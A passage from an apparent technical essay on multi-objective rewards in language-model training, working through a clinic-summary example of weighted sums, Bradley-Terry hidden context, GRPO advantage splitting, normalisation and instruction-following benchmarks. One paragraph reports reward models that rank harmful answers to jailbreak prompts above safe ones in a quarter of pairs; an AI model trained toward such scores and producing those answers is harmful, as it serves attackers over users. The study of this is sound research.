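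A defender of single scores can also question whether the collisions at the start of this section are a fault. If the clinic really values an accurate summary in the wrong format and an inaccurate one in the right format equally, then equal scores are correct. Finding the most valuable response requires knowing the value of each response, but not why two responses are equally bad. The clinic would probably disagree that these two are equally bad, but giving accuracy more weight in the score would fix that.

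### Is a single reward enough?

Researchers in reinforcement learning have argued about this more generally. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising reward in a sufficiently rich environment. They define reward as a single number at each time step, which they say "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They regard methods designed for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

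Silver and colleagues give an example of a program learning several skills from a single number. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, received a reward of zero until the end of a game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, yet it learned openings, how to balance attack and defence, and when to play safe. They also answer the objection that a reward signal contains too little information. They argue that an agent can learn which features of its observations predict later reward, and that those predictions give it richer feedback than the reward alone. They don't guarantee how quickly the agent will learn.

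Go is a favourable case because its reward has no measurement error. The rules determine who has won, and winning is all that the player wants. The measurement claim is about rewards that a model has to infer from people's choices, and AlphaZero's success provides little evidence about those.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that intelligent agents usually have several conflicting objectives and should receive a separate reward for each. They accept that a single reward could produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation. Their main technical objection is that a weighted sum of the objectives can't select every reasonable compromise between them.

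Suppose the clinic can choose between three summaries, scored from 0 to 1 on completeness and brevity. A thorough one scores 1 on completeness and 0 on brevity, a terse one scores the reverse, and a middling one scores 0.4 on both. For any weights that add up to 1, the middling summary gets 0.4 and one of the others gets at least 0.5. The middling summary therefore never has the highest weighted sum, although it may be the only one a patient could use. Vamplew and colleagues describe such options as lying in a concave region of the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another.

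This limit applies to weighted sums, not to all single scores. If the clinic multiplies the two scores instead, it still gets one number per summary, and the middling summary gets 0.16 while the others get 0. Vamplew and colleagues' other example is a lexicographic ordering, in which any gain in accuracy, however small, outweighs any gain in brevity. No single number can represent such an ordering when both qualities vary continuously. But for four requirements that a response either meets or misses, the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 can represent it, because each weight exceeds the sum of the smaller ones.

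Vamplew and colleagues' remaining arguments are mostly practical. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when people change their priorities, and developers can use the separate values to find out "exactly what went wrong". They accept that an agent trained on a single reward might develop its own internal signals for different objectives, as they think evolution did in animals, but they argue that designing the separate rewards directly is easier and safer. They also reverse Silver and colleagues' point about generality, since a single reward is a special case of a list of rewards, with only one entry.

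*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which a goal can be expressed as a single reward. It builds on classical expected utility theory, which sets four conditions. A person's preferences must rank every pair of outcomes and contain no cycles. Someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a coin toss between A and a third outcome, C, to a coin toss between B and C. If an outcome ranks between two others, the person must find some gamble between those two equally good. A fifth condition applies when each reward can depend only on the agent's latest experience, but it matters less for a reward model, which reads the whole response before scoring it.

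Some reasonable goals break these conditions. Bowling and colleagues show this for goals that maximise one reward while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose the clinic's rule is that no more than 5% of summaries may name the drug. Model B writes more useful summaries than model A, but it names the drug in 8% of them and A does so in only 4%, so the clinic chooses A. Now suppose half of all reports go to a third model that never names the drug. The overall rates fall to 2% with A and 4% with B, both within the limit, so the clinic prefers B. Its preference reverses even though the third model is the same in both cases, which breaks the third condition. No single reward for each summary, averaged over summaries, can represent that rule.

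The clinic's original instruction doesn't have this problem because it sets requirements for each summary rather than a rate across many, and a large enough penalty can represent a strict word limit. The first of the four conditions is harder to dismiss. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that expressing a goal as a reward rules out goals that people can't compare or measure on a common scale. A labeler may have no view on whether a kinder summary is better than a more exact one, but still has to choose between them.

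So a suitable single score exists for most instructions like the clinic's, but whether training on preferences finds it depends partly on who gives the preferences.

### When raters weigh requirements differently

The example of the two prices assumed that everyone valued the requirements alike. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when people value them differently. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model as input, such as the rater's identity, a lapse of attention, or the requirement the rater had in mind.

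Suppose that 80% of raters slightly prefer the clinic's 95-word summary to a 75-word one, valuing the longer at 1 and the shorter at 0.9. The other 20% care strongly about the word limit and value the longer at 0 and the shorter at 1. The average value is 0.80 for the longer summary and 0.92 for the shorter. But 80% of the choices favour the longer summary, so Bradley-Terry training scores it about 1.4 points higher. More data from the same raters would make this estimate more precise without correcting the order.

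Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and all pairs equally common, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response wins against the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that works the same way. With more than two responses, this isn't the same as a simple majority vote either.

Adding a third summary can change which one the reward model scores highest. Let S be the 75-word summary, L the 95-word one, and X a clumsier version of L. Suppose that 60% of raters put the word limit first and rank them S, L, X, while 40% ignore it and rank them L, X, S. S wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. L wins 40% against S but 100% against X, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore gives its highest score to L, which breaks the word limit, although most raters prefer S to L. Without X in the data, S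 would have scored highest. How much the word limit appears to affect the model's scores therefore depends on which other responses the developer included.

Hidden context does not do this when it acts like random noise, independent and identically distributed for every response. The learned scores then rank responses by their average value, under mild further conditions, so ordinary carelessness does little harm when there is enough data. The problem comes from consistent differences in what raters care about. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone. A comparison records which response a rater prefers but not how much it matters to that rater, so very different sets of values can produce the same choices.

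They tested the idea on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each part and one on the whole dataset, without marking which pairs came from which part. They then gave the models pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

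| Training data | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of judgement kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but still ranked the harmful response higher in a quarter of the pairs. This result supports the measurement claim in a setting where the raters' instructions differed by design. It is weaker evidence about a word limit, which every rater can see in the prompt.

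Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by predicting a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single value. A wide range suggests that the response does well by one standard and badly by another. In one version, ranking responses by the first percentile of their range reduced the share of pairs in which the harmful response ranked higher from 32.1% to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, two points below that of the ordinary model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The first percentile is still one number per response, so this improvement didn't require separate scores for the two.

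## Theory: how one number changes the policy

Suppose a judge scored all four of the clinic's requirements without error. The measurement claim would no longer matter, but the combination and credit claims still would, because the developer would add the scores into one reward and apply the resulting advantage to every token.

### One group of four summaries

The policy writes four summaries of the medical report. Each requirement has a weight of 0.25, and a summary either meets it or misses it. The 95-word summary misses only the length requirement, so its reward is 0.75. The second summary is inaccurate but meets the other three requirements, so it also gets 0.75. The third is accurate and short but has no bullets and names the drug, so it gets 0.5. The fourth meets all four requirements and gets 1. The mean reward is 0.75.

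Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, a preprint on training from rubrics, split each response's advantage exactly into one share per requirement. They use a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. Let zᵢⱼ be 1 if response i meets requirement j and 0 if it doesn't, let wⱼ be the requirement's weight, and let z̄ⱼ be the fraction of the group that meets it. Then

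Aᵢⱼ = wⱼ · (zᵢⱼ − z̄ⱼ), and Aᵢ = Aᵢ₁ + Aᵢ₂ + … + Aᵢ_M.

Three of the four summaries meet each requirement, so meeting a requirement contributes 0.25 × 0.25 = +0.0625, and missing it contributes 0.25 × (−0.75) = −0.1875.

| What the summary misses | Accuracy | Length | Bullets | Drug name | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.0625 | −0.1875 | +0.0625 | +0.0625 | 0 |
| Accuracy | −0.1875 | +0.0625 | +0.0625 | +0.0625 | 0 |
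| Bullets and drug name | +0.0625 | +0.0625 | −0.1875 | −0.1875 | −0.25 |
| Nothing | +0.0625 | +0.0625 | +0.0625 | +0.0625 | +0.25 |

The 95-word summary gets an advantage of zero because its three successes cancel its failure on length. It therefore adds nothing to the update, which neither reinforces its accurate content nor discourages its length. The summary that names the drug gets an advantage of −0.25 on every token, so training makes its accurate sentences less likely along with the drug's name.

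Zhu and colleagues state the general result as Proposition 1, which compares ordinary training with an ideal allocation that gives each token its own credit for each requirement. The ideal credits for a requirement need only average, over the tokens, to that requirement's share. Ordinary training replaces each requirement's credits with their average and adds up the averages, so every token gets Aᵢ whatever the ideal was. The mean squared error per token, summed over the requirements, equals the sum of the variances of each requirement's ideal credits across the response. Shares that add up to zero give every token zero credit, however large they are individually. If a token's ideal total has the opposite sign to Aᵢ, training pushes that token in the wrong direction.

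Suppose the last bullet makes up a third of the 95-word summary's tokens and is entirely responsible for the length violation. The ideal length credit is then −0.5625 on each of those tokens and zero on the rest, which averages −0.1875. The other three requirements add 0.1875 to every token. Each token in the last bullet should therefore get −0.375 and each token in the first two bullets +0.1875, but the single score gives them all zero. The error in the proposition is the variance of the length credits across tokens, about 0.07.

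The proposition is correct, but it holds for any allocation with the right averages, including one that assigns the blame for the length to the first bullet. It measures how much detail ordinary training loses relative to a chosen ideal, but it doesn't show which ideal is right. Zhu and colleagues also counted how often a response's advantage had the opposite sign to at least one of its shares. The rate reached 54.6% in training on medical questions and 50.4% on scientific ones. Mixed results on a rubric make such disagreements inevitable, so their frequency doesn't show how much harm they do.

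### Adding the updates back together

The main reply to both claims is that separate updates give the same total. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the log probability of the whole response. Response i then contributes Aᵢ · gᵢ to the update, and since Aᵢ is the sum of its shares,

Aᵢ · gᵢ = Aᵢ₁ · gᵢ + Aᵢ₂ · gᵢ + Aᵢ₃ · gᵢ + Aᵢ₄ · gᵢ.

A developer could compute separate updates for accuracy, length, bullets and the drug's name, then add them up. The sum would match the update from the single reward for every response, not just on average. For the 95-word summary, the four updates would cancel just as the four shares do. Splitting the reward into separate scores therefore changes nothing by itself if the developer only adds them back together. Bhattarai and colleagues accept this about their own rubrics, and attribute the benefit to how the judge measures a response rather than to how GRPO uses the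 result.

The equality still holds after dividing by the standard deviation of the total reward, because every share is divided by the same number. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets this division as a step size that adapts to each prompt.

Clipping can break the equality if the developer applies it to each requirement separately. Suppose training has already made a token 1.3 times as likely as when the policy wrote the response, and the clipping margin allows at most 1.2. If one requirement gives the token +0.2 and another gives it −0.1, the total is +0.1, and clipping blocks any further increase. Separate clipping blocks only the +0.2, so the −0.1 still makes the token less likely. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), which trains a controller for humanoid robots, compares combining objectives before and after clipping, and *ORPG* (2026) keeps a separately clipped objective for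 each reward. The difference disappears when the developer uses each batch of responses for only one update, because no token's probability has changed yet.

### Does sharing credit point training in the wrong direction?

Zhu and colleagues' ideal suggests that equal credit for all tokens is a crude approximation. For maximising the average reward, however, it's exactly what the mathematics prescribes. The average reward is

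J = Σ π(y) · r(y),

summed over all possible responses y. Changing the parameters changes the probabilities, and the gradient of π(y) is π(y) times the gradient of log π(y). Therefore

∇J = E[ r(y) · ∇log π(y) ] = E[ r(y) · Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | prompt and earlier tokens) ].

The reward for the whole response multiplies the term for every token. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update if the baseline doesn't depend on the response, because ∇log π(y) averages to zero. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) proves this for a baseline computed from earlier responses. GRPO's baseline includes the response's own reward. *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (2026) shows that, without clipping or division by the standard deviation, this only multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G for a group of G responses. With four summaries the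 factor is three quarters, and a higher learning rate makes up for it.

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) applies this argument to language models. In its first theorem, each token has its own true reward, and the response's reward is the sum of these, possibly with later tokens discounted. A developer can then estimate the gradient without bias from the total alone, whatever the individual rewards are.

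A small example shows why training doesn't, on average, penalise tokens that have no effect on the reward. Suppose the policy opens the first bullet with one of two phrases of equal length and independently writes a short or a long last bullet, with each choice made at even odds. Only the long ending breaks the word limit. If the reward is 1 for keeping to the limit and the baseline is 0.5, the opening phrase gets +0.5 when a short ending follows and −0.5 when a long one does. These values average zero, so training doesn't systematically favour either phrase.

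Each push is still a mistake, and the pushes rarely cancel exactly in a finite sample. Over n summaries containing the phrase, the average push is typically 0.5/√n in size, which is 0.25 for four summaries and about 0.06 for 64. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) makes a similar point about PPO, where one reward at the end influences every token's advantage. The advantages then tend to share a sign, especially if the value function predicts poorly, and the updates become noisy and unstable.

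Sharing the reward therefore adds noise to the policy update without biasing its average, so the credit claim is right only if it refers to noise. The noise could still matter a great deal in practice because it determines how many responses the policy needs to learn from. But it affects only the speed and stability of learning, and a larger sample is one way to reduce it.

The same reasoning limits what a developer can gain from separate scores. More accurate scores, a rule other than addition for combining them, separate normalisation of each score, or credit assigned to particular tokens can help. The case for more accurate scores rests on the previous section's arguments about measurement. The other three change the update even when the scores are already perfect.

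### Rules other than addition

Under a weighted sum, success on one requirement can offset failure on another. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training agents that act as caregivers, gives an example. An agent that scores 8 for reaching its goal but commits a safety violation could get a higher advantage than a safe agent that scores 5. More accurate scores would not prevent this, because the weights themselves allow it.

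*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that removes it. A response earns the reward for one requirement only if its score on a more important requirement reaches a threshold. The clinic could reward length, bullets and the drug's name only when the summary is accurate. The table shows how this rule and the all-or-nothing rule change the advantages in the group of four, which are still not divided by the standard deviation.

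| What the summary misses | Weighted sum | All or nothing | Other requirements count only if accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0 | −0.25 | +0.1875 |
| Accuracy | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5625 |
| Bullets and drug name | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.0625 |
| Nothing | +0.25 | +0.75 | +0.4375 |

The conditional rule still gives each summary a single number, but it makes the 95-word summary more likely and the inaccurate one much less likely, whereas the weighted sum treated them alike. The all-or-nothing rule also prevents success on one requirement from making up for failure on another, but it gives the three faulty summaries the same score. If all four summaries had a fault, they would all score zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

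Another option is to judge a response by its worst requirement. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) tests one such method, the Tchebycheff rule. The rule measures how far each score falls below the best value seen so far, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and uses the largest result as a penalty. In the previous section, a weighted sum could never select the middling summary that scored 0.4 on both completeness and brevity. With weights of 0.5 and a best value of 1 on each requirement, that summary's penalty is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. The thorough and terse summaries each have a penalty of 0.5, so the middling summary has the smallest penalty and is selected.

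A developer can also apply a rule to averages over many responses, such as the clinic's 5% limit on summaries that name the drug. For a function f of several average rewards J₁, J₂ and so on, *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (2021) obtains the gradient from the chain rule:

∇f = (∂f/∂J₁) · ∇J₁ + (∂f/∂J₂) · ∇J₂ + …

At any moment this is still a weighted sum of gradients, but the weights change with the policy. If the penalty begins at 5%, naming the drug has zero weight while the rate is below 5% and nonzero weight once the rate exceeds it.

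### Normalising each score separately

Liu and colleagues' main proposal is to change when GRPO normalises the rewards. They consider groups of two responses, scored on two requirements worth one point each. The rewards are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in scale, so GRPO gives −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups, even though the better response meets one requirement in the first group and both in the second.

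Their method, also called GDPO, normalises the scores on each requirement within the group and then adds them. The advantages become ±0.71 in the first group and ±1.41 in the second, before GDPO rescales them across the whole batch. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also separates the two groups, giving ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues reply that in larger groups GDPO produces many more distinct sets of advantages than this simpler change. A higher count doesn't by itself make a method better, since adding random noise to the rewards would also raise it.

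Liu and colleagues also get one of their examples wrong. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages to three responses that each earn a total of 1, two by meeting only the first requirement and one by meeting only the second. The normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first requirement and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second. With the equal weights in their formula, these add up to zero for every response. GDPO doesn't help the clinic's 95-word summary either, because every requirement in that group has the same spread and the shares cancel as before.

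Separate normalisation makes a difference when the spreads differ. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, work out the objective that each method follows. Adding the rewards first and leaving their scale alone maximises

w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w_K J_K,

where each J is the average reward for one requirement. GDPO instead replaces each weight w with w/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of that requirement's scores among the responses to the prompt. The result treats the standard deviations as constants and ignores the KL penalty and clipping.

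Suppose only one of 64 summaries names the drug, while half of them exceed the word limit. The standard deviations of the two scores are about 0.12 and 0.5, so naming the drug counts about four times as much as length on that prompt, even if the clinic gave them equal weights. The extra weight might be welcome when a rare failure is serious, but the formula would also add it when the failure is trivial. The effect is small in small groups. With four responses and pass-or-fail scores, Olaleye and colleagues find that the standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58 unless it is zero.

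*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that normalising scores separately generally distinguishes combinations with the same total, but the policy still gets one advantage per response. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes separate normalisation as an implicit reweighting under which conflicting preferences can still interfere with each other. The formula from Olaleye and colleagues supports the claim that separate normalisation is an implicit reweighting.

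Correlations between requirements also make a weight harder to interpret. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1, bullets have a weight of 0.3, and the two normalised scores have a correlation of 0.5. The covariance between the weighted total and the bullet score is then 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.8, because accurate summaries also tend to have bullets. Olaleye and colleagues study a correction that removes this overlap before adding the scores. But with weights of 1 and 0.3, the correction gives the bullet score a negative weight whenever the correlation is above 0.55. Training then rewards the policy for missing the bullet requirement when accuracy is held fixed.

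### Aiming credit at particular tokens

Some tokens can't affect whether a requirement is met, and removing their credit for it reduces noise without introducing bias. If a summary breaks a requirement by naming the drug in its first bullet, the later bullets can't undo the failure, so the developer can leave it out of their credit. This follows from a standard reinforcement learning result that rewards earned before an action don't affect its expected gradient.

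*Factored Policy Gradients* (2021) extends the principle to several objectives. The developer maps which actions influence which objectives and omits each action's credit for objectives it can't affect. The estimate remains unbiased if the map is correct, and the omitted terms no longer add variance.

In language, it is hard to map correctly which words affect which requirement. Every word in the clinic's summary counts towards the limit, so a wordy first bullet makes a breach more likely even if the eightieth word comes in the last one. Early words also influence what the policy writes later. Penalising only the last bullet for the length, as in the example of ideal credit above, would therefore bias the update.

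Zhu and colleagues estimate relevance from the policy itself. They add one criterion to the prompt and measure how much this changes the policy's probabilities for the next token at each point in the response. Tokens where the probabilities change most get more of that criterion's share, through weights that average 1 over the response. The credit for token t is

Âᵢ,ₜ = Aᵢ₁ · ωᵢ₁,ₜ + Aᵢ₂ · ωᵢ₂,ₜ + … + Aᵢ_M · ωᵢ_M,ₜ,

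where ω is the token's weight for each criterion. If all the weights are 1, this is ordinary training. To save computation, they use unequal weights only for the criteria with the largest shares, two per response in their experiments. The 95-word summary can now contribute to the update, because its positive and negative shares need not fall on the same tokens.

They prove that this keeps the sign and average of every share. It also puts less credit on irrelevant tokens than equal weighting does, provided that relevant tokens have higher relevance scores on average and the weights aren't too concentrated. Neither result implies that the expected update is unbiased. Each token has its own gradient, so two allocations with the same average over the tokens can still move the policy in different directions. *ARCA* (2026) notes that token weights leave the reward unchanged. That is also true of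 weights that are zero on the first bullet's tokens, which stop the policy from learning how to write that bullet.

Aimed credit thus reduces noise but may introduce bias. This trade-off may be worthwhile when groups are small and the relevance scores are good. Zhu and colleagues report that aimed credit improved their results, but the theory doesn't establish how often the trade-off is worthwhile.

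### How training learns a compromise

None of this explains why meeting one requirement might be learned at the expense of another. Lu and Jiang offer an explanation based on which qualities occur together in the policy's own responses. They consider a small training step that raises the average total score s while a KL penalty keeps the policy close to its previous version. The best such step multiplies the probability of each response by e^(ηs), where η is the step size, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Expanding this for small η gives their covariance law:

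change in the average of rₘ ≈ η · Cov(rₘ, s).

Here rₘ is the score on requirement m. The covariance is over the policy's current responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. The score on a requirement rises if responses with higher total scores tend to do better on it, and falls if they tend to do worse.

When s is a weighted sum with weights λ, the covariance splits into

Cov(rₘ, s) = λₘ · Var(rₘ) + Σ λⱼ · Cov(rₘ, rⱼ), summed over the other requirements j.

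The first term is never negative, so a requirement can get worse only if responses that do well on it tend to do badly on others, by enough to outweigh that term. If the requirements vary independently, adding their scores doesn't make any of them worse, at least to first order.

Combining scores into one number can make the requirements improve at very different speeds. If the policy passes a requirement with probability q, its pass-or-fail score has variance q(1 − q). Suppose half the summaries have the right bullets and only 5% are accurate. The variances are then 0.25 and about 0.05, so with equal weights, bullets initially improve about five times as fast as accuracy. Liu and colleagues observe that models often concentrate on the easier of two rewards whatever the weights are. Part of that could be due to this difference in speed, which can occur without any trade-off between the rewards.

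Lu and Jiang illustrate an actual loss with a policy that writes only two responses. Suppose the clinic's policy writes a complete summary or a terse one at even odds, and the reward is the average of completeness and brevity. The complete summary scores 1 and 0.2, for a total of 0.6. The terse one scores 0.4 and 1, for a total of 0.7. With two responses, the covariance between completeness and the total is

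p(1 − p) × (1 − 0.4) × (0.6 − 0.7) = 0.25 × 0.6 × (−0.1) = −0.015,

where p is the probability of the terse summary. The covariance for brevity is 0.25 × (0.2 − 1) × (0.6 − 0.7), or +0.02. Training therefore raises brevity and lowers completeness.

With a step size of 1, each step adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the terse summary. Its probability rises from 50% to 52.5% after one step, 73% after ten and 99% after 50. Over the same steps, average completeness falls from 0.70 to 0.685, 0.56 and then 0.40, while the average total rises from 0.65 to 0.70. Every score in this example is accurate, and every step increases the reward as intended.

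The law is exact only when update steps are very small and the policy can adjust each response's probability freely. A real model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so changing one probability changes others. Lu and Jiang extend the result to networks with shared parameters and to clipped updates, but the guarantee requires further conditions, including that clipping removes little of the gradient.

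### Compromise without conflict, and conflict without a way out

The two-response example included no better response. Now suppose the policy initially writes a well-edited summary 1% of the time, which scores 0.9 on both completeness and brevity, and splits the other 99% equally between the complete and terse summaries. Average completeness still falls at first, because the edited summary is too rare to change the sign of the covariance. With exact updates and a step size of 1, it drops from 0.70 to about 0.59 after a dozen steps. It then recovers to about 0.85 by step 30 and approaches 0.9 as the edited summary makes up nearly all of the policy's responses.

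Optimizing the single reward could lead to the better summary, but a real policy may never get that far because it learns from samples. If a summary has a 1% chance of being sampled, a group of four samples would include it only about 4% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47% of the time. If the policy never writes the edited summary, the reward can't make it more likely. Training then settles on a learned compromise that sacrifices completeness, even though a response that meets both requirements well exists. Better exploration or examples of good summaries could help without any change to the reward.

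Lu and Jiang report that requirements interfered in their experiments even though the gradients for different objectives rarely opposed each other. Their law doesn't fully explain this. If no two gradients oppose each other, their weighted sum doesn't oppose any of them either, and a small enough step along it can't make any objective worse. The interference must then come from something this argument leaves out, such as sampling noise, steps that are too large, or an optimiser that rescales the gradient.

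A true conflict is different because no response can meet both requirements well. If the medical report has 30 important findings, no summary under 80 words can explain them all to a patient. Neither more exploration nor finer credit assignment would help, so someone has to decide what to give up.

Every reward sets a priority among the requirements, explicitly or implicitly. In the two-response example, equal weights favour the terse summary. Raising the weight on completeness above about 0.57 reverses the choice, and the clinic may have had no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.6. A conditional reward makes the priority explicit by counting brevity only once completeness reaches a threshold.

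Using separate gradients also requires a priority order. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) ranks its objectives, and when two gradients conflict, it removes the part of the lower-ranked gradient that opposes the higher-ranked one. Suppose the gradient for completeness is (1, 0) and the gradient for brevity is (−0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (0.4, 0.8), so brevity cancels more than half of the progress on completeness. If completeness ranks higher, the method changes the brevity gradient to (0, 0.8), and the sum becomes (1, 0.8). If brevity ranks higher, the method changes the completeness gradient instead. The method needs a separate score for each objective, and the clinic has to supply the ranking.

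## Tests of reward models on responses that miss a requirement

Several benchmarks published since early 2025 directly test the measurement claim by checking whether a reward model scores a response that meets every requirement above one that doesn't. Scalar reward models do badly on most of them, but so do many language models acting as judges, which makes it harder to attribute the poor results to the single score.

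### Several requirements, one of them missed

In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) built IFBench, a benchmark of 444 cases. Pyatkin and colleagues later gave the same name to a test of policies. Peng and colleagues started from 500 short instructions in a public collection. GPT-4o added three to five requirements to each, covering content, style, length, keywords and format, and worked them into the wording of the instruction. Peng and colleagues then used GPT-4o to find contradictory instructions, which they removed.

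GPT-4o also wrote eight responses to each instruction. Peng and colleagues used an automated check to find a response that met every requirement, then paired it with a response that missed at least one. They chose the faulty responses so that the number and type of missed requirements varied. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the higher score to the response that met every requirement, so random guessing would get 50% of pairs right.

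| Scorer | Three or more missed (47 cases) | Two missed (133) | One missed (264) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B reward model | 78.7% | 69.2% | 53.8% |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B reward model | 87.2% | 68.4% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B reward model | 78.7% | 69.2% | 59.8% |
| ArmoRM, 8B reward model | 72.3% | 66.2% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 85.1% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| o3-mini as judge | 81.9% | 76.3% | 64.6% |
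| ArmoRM plus added checks | 78.7% | 69.2% | 78.0% |

The last column is the closest to the clinic's choice between a 95-word summary and an equally accurate 75-word one. The six reward models that Peng and colleagues tested averaged only 57% there. With 264 cases, the margin of error is about six points, so INF-ORM's 53.8% can't be distinguished from guessing on this test.

Accuracy rises with the number of missed requirements. This would happen if the score subtracted a small penalty for each one, but it would also happen with any noisy scorer, and GPT-4o shows the same pattern. Peng and colleagues don't report accuracy by type of requirement, so it's unclear whether the models overlook a broken word limit more often than, say, the wrong tone.

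The labels may also be unreliable. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4o as the annotator for this benchmark and criticises such benchmarks for lacking human verification. If GPT-4o did produce the labels, it disagreed with them in 46% of the cases with one missed requirement. Either it overlooked faults when it judged whole responses, or some of the labels are wrong.

### Adding program checks

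Peng and colleagues' remedy is a system, RewardAgent. A language model extracts the hard requirements from the instruction and writes a short Python program to check each one. The system runs the programs, averages the results, and adds the average to ArmoRM's score. When an instruction calls for factual claims, the system also adds a score for factual accuracy.

With GPT-4o mini as the language model, accuracy on cases with one missed requirement rose from 59.5% to 78.0%. To test whether the programs were responsible, Peng and colleagues replaced them with a single direct score from GPT-4o mini and kept the rest of the system. Accuracy over all 444 cases fell from 75.5% to 60.4%, so the gain depended on running the programs, and adding a score from another model was not enough.

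RewardAgent still gives each response in a pair a single score, the sum of its component scores. ArmoRM's original score evidently lacked information about the requirements, and adding that information to the same single score fixed much of the problem. ArmoRM's separate outputs had not supplied this information. Wang and colleagues built the model to score several qualities and then combine them, but on these cases it did no better than the ordinary 8B Skywork model.

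### One requirement, four responses

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) controls more carefully for differences in quality. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six parts, including 160 in the part called Precise Instruction Following. Each of those 160 prompts combines a user's question with one added requirement, such as answering without the letter "u" or ending every sentence with an emoji. Programs check whether each response meets the requirement. The reward model must give its highest score to the one response out of four that does, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

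All four responses to a prompt come from the same language model. If they came from different models, a strong model might give a good answer that misses the requirement while a weak model gives a poor answer that meets it. Malik and colleagues say it isn't clear which a reward model should prefer. They also removed the strictest word-level requirements, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because responses that met them were often much worse as answers. They checked by hand that meeting the requirement had not otherwise harmed the response.

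These choices make a low score easier to interpret, because the complete response really should win. But they also remove most conflicts between a requirement and the quality of the answer, and constraint interference is a claim about conflicts. Because each prompt has only one added requirement, the test can show whether a score reflects that requirement but not whether one requirement crowds out another.

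The table gives accuracy on five of the six parts. The sixth has questions with several correct answers and uses a different scoring rule. Malik and colleagues tested the judges in two ways, asking them to pick the best of the four responses or to rate each one separately, and reported whichever worked better.

| Scorer | Precise instructions | Factuality | Mathematics | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
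| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B reward model | 66.3% | 84.6% | 77.6% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 61.9% | 75.5% | 89.8% | 88.1% | 80.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 54.4% | 73.3% | 75.0% | 90.3% | 92.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 as judge | 41.9% | 82.7% | 74.9% | 89.5% | 86.2% |
| Malik and colleagues' 70B reward model | 41.9% | 81.3% | 69.9% | 88.4% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B reward model | 40.3% | 73.7% | 70.5% | 94.2% | 93.2% |

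Every scorer in the table, including the judges, did worst on precise instructions. In the Focus part, the wrong responses answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked, and reward models detect those more than 85% of the time. They are much worse at detecting a good answer that breaks a rule about form.

Scores have since improved, mainly for judges. When Wen and colleagues ran the precise-instruction prompts in 2026, Gemini 3 Flash scored 79.4%, GPT-5 mini 71.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 68.1%. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 64.4%, the best of the three scalar models they tried.

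### Judging requirements one at a time

Wen and colleagues' benchmark, IF-RewardBench, uses human labels for most requirements and programs for the rest. It has 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 requirements each, and about seven responses per instruction, all from one model. A response counts as better than another only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more. The better response is longer in 49% of pairs, so length does not indicate which response is better.

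Wen and colleagues use Kendall's τ to measure how well the scorers rank the responses. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random rankings. They had general language models judge in two ways. In overall judging, a model compared two responses at a time. In checklist judging, it marked each requirement on a list as met or missed, and the response's score was the share of requirements met.

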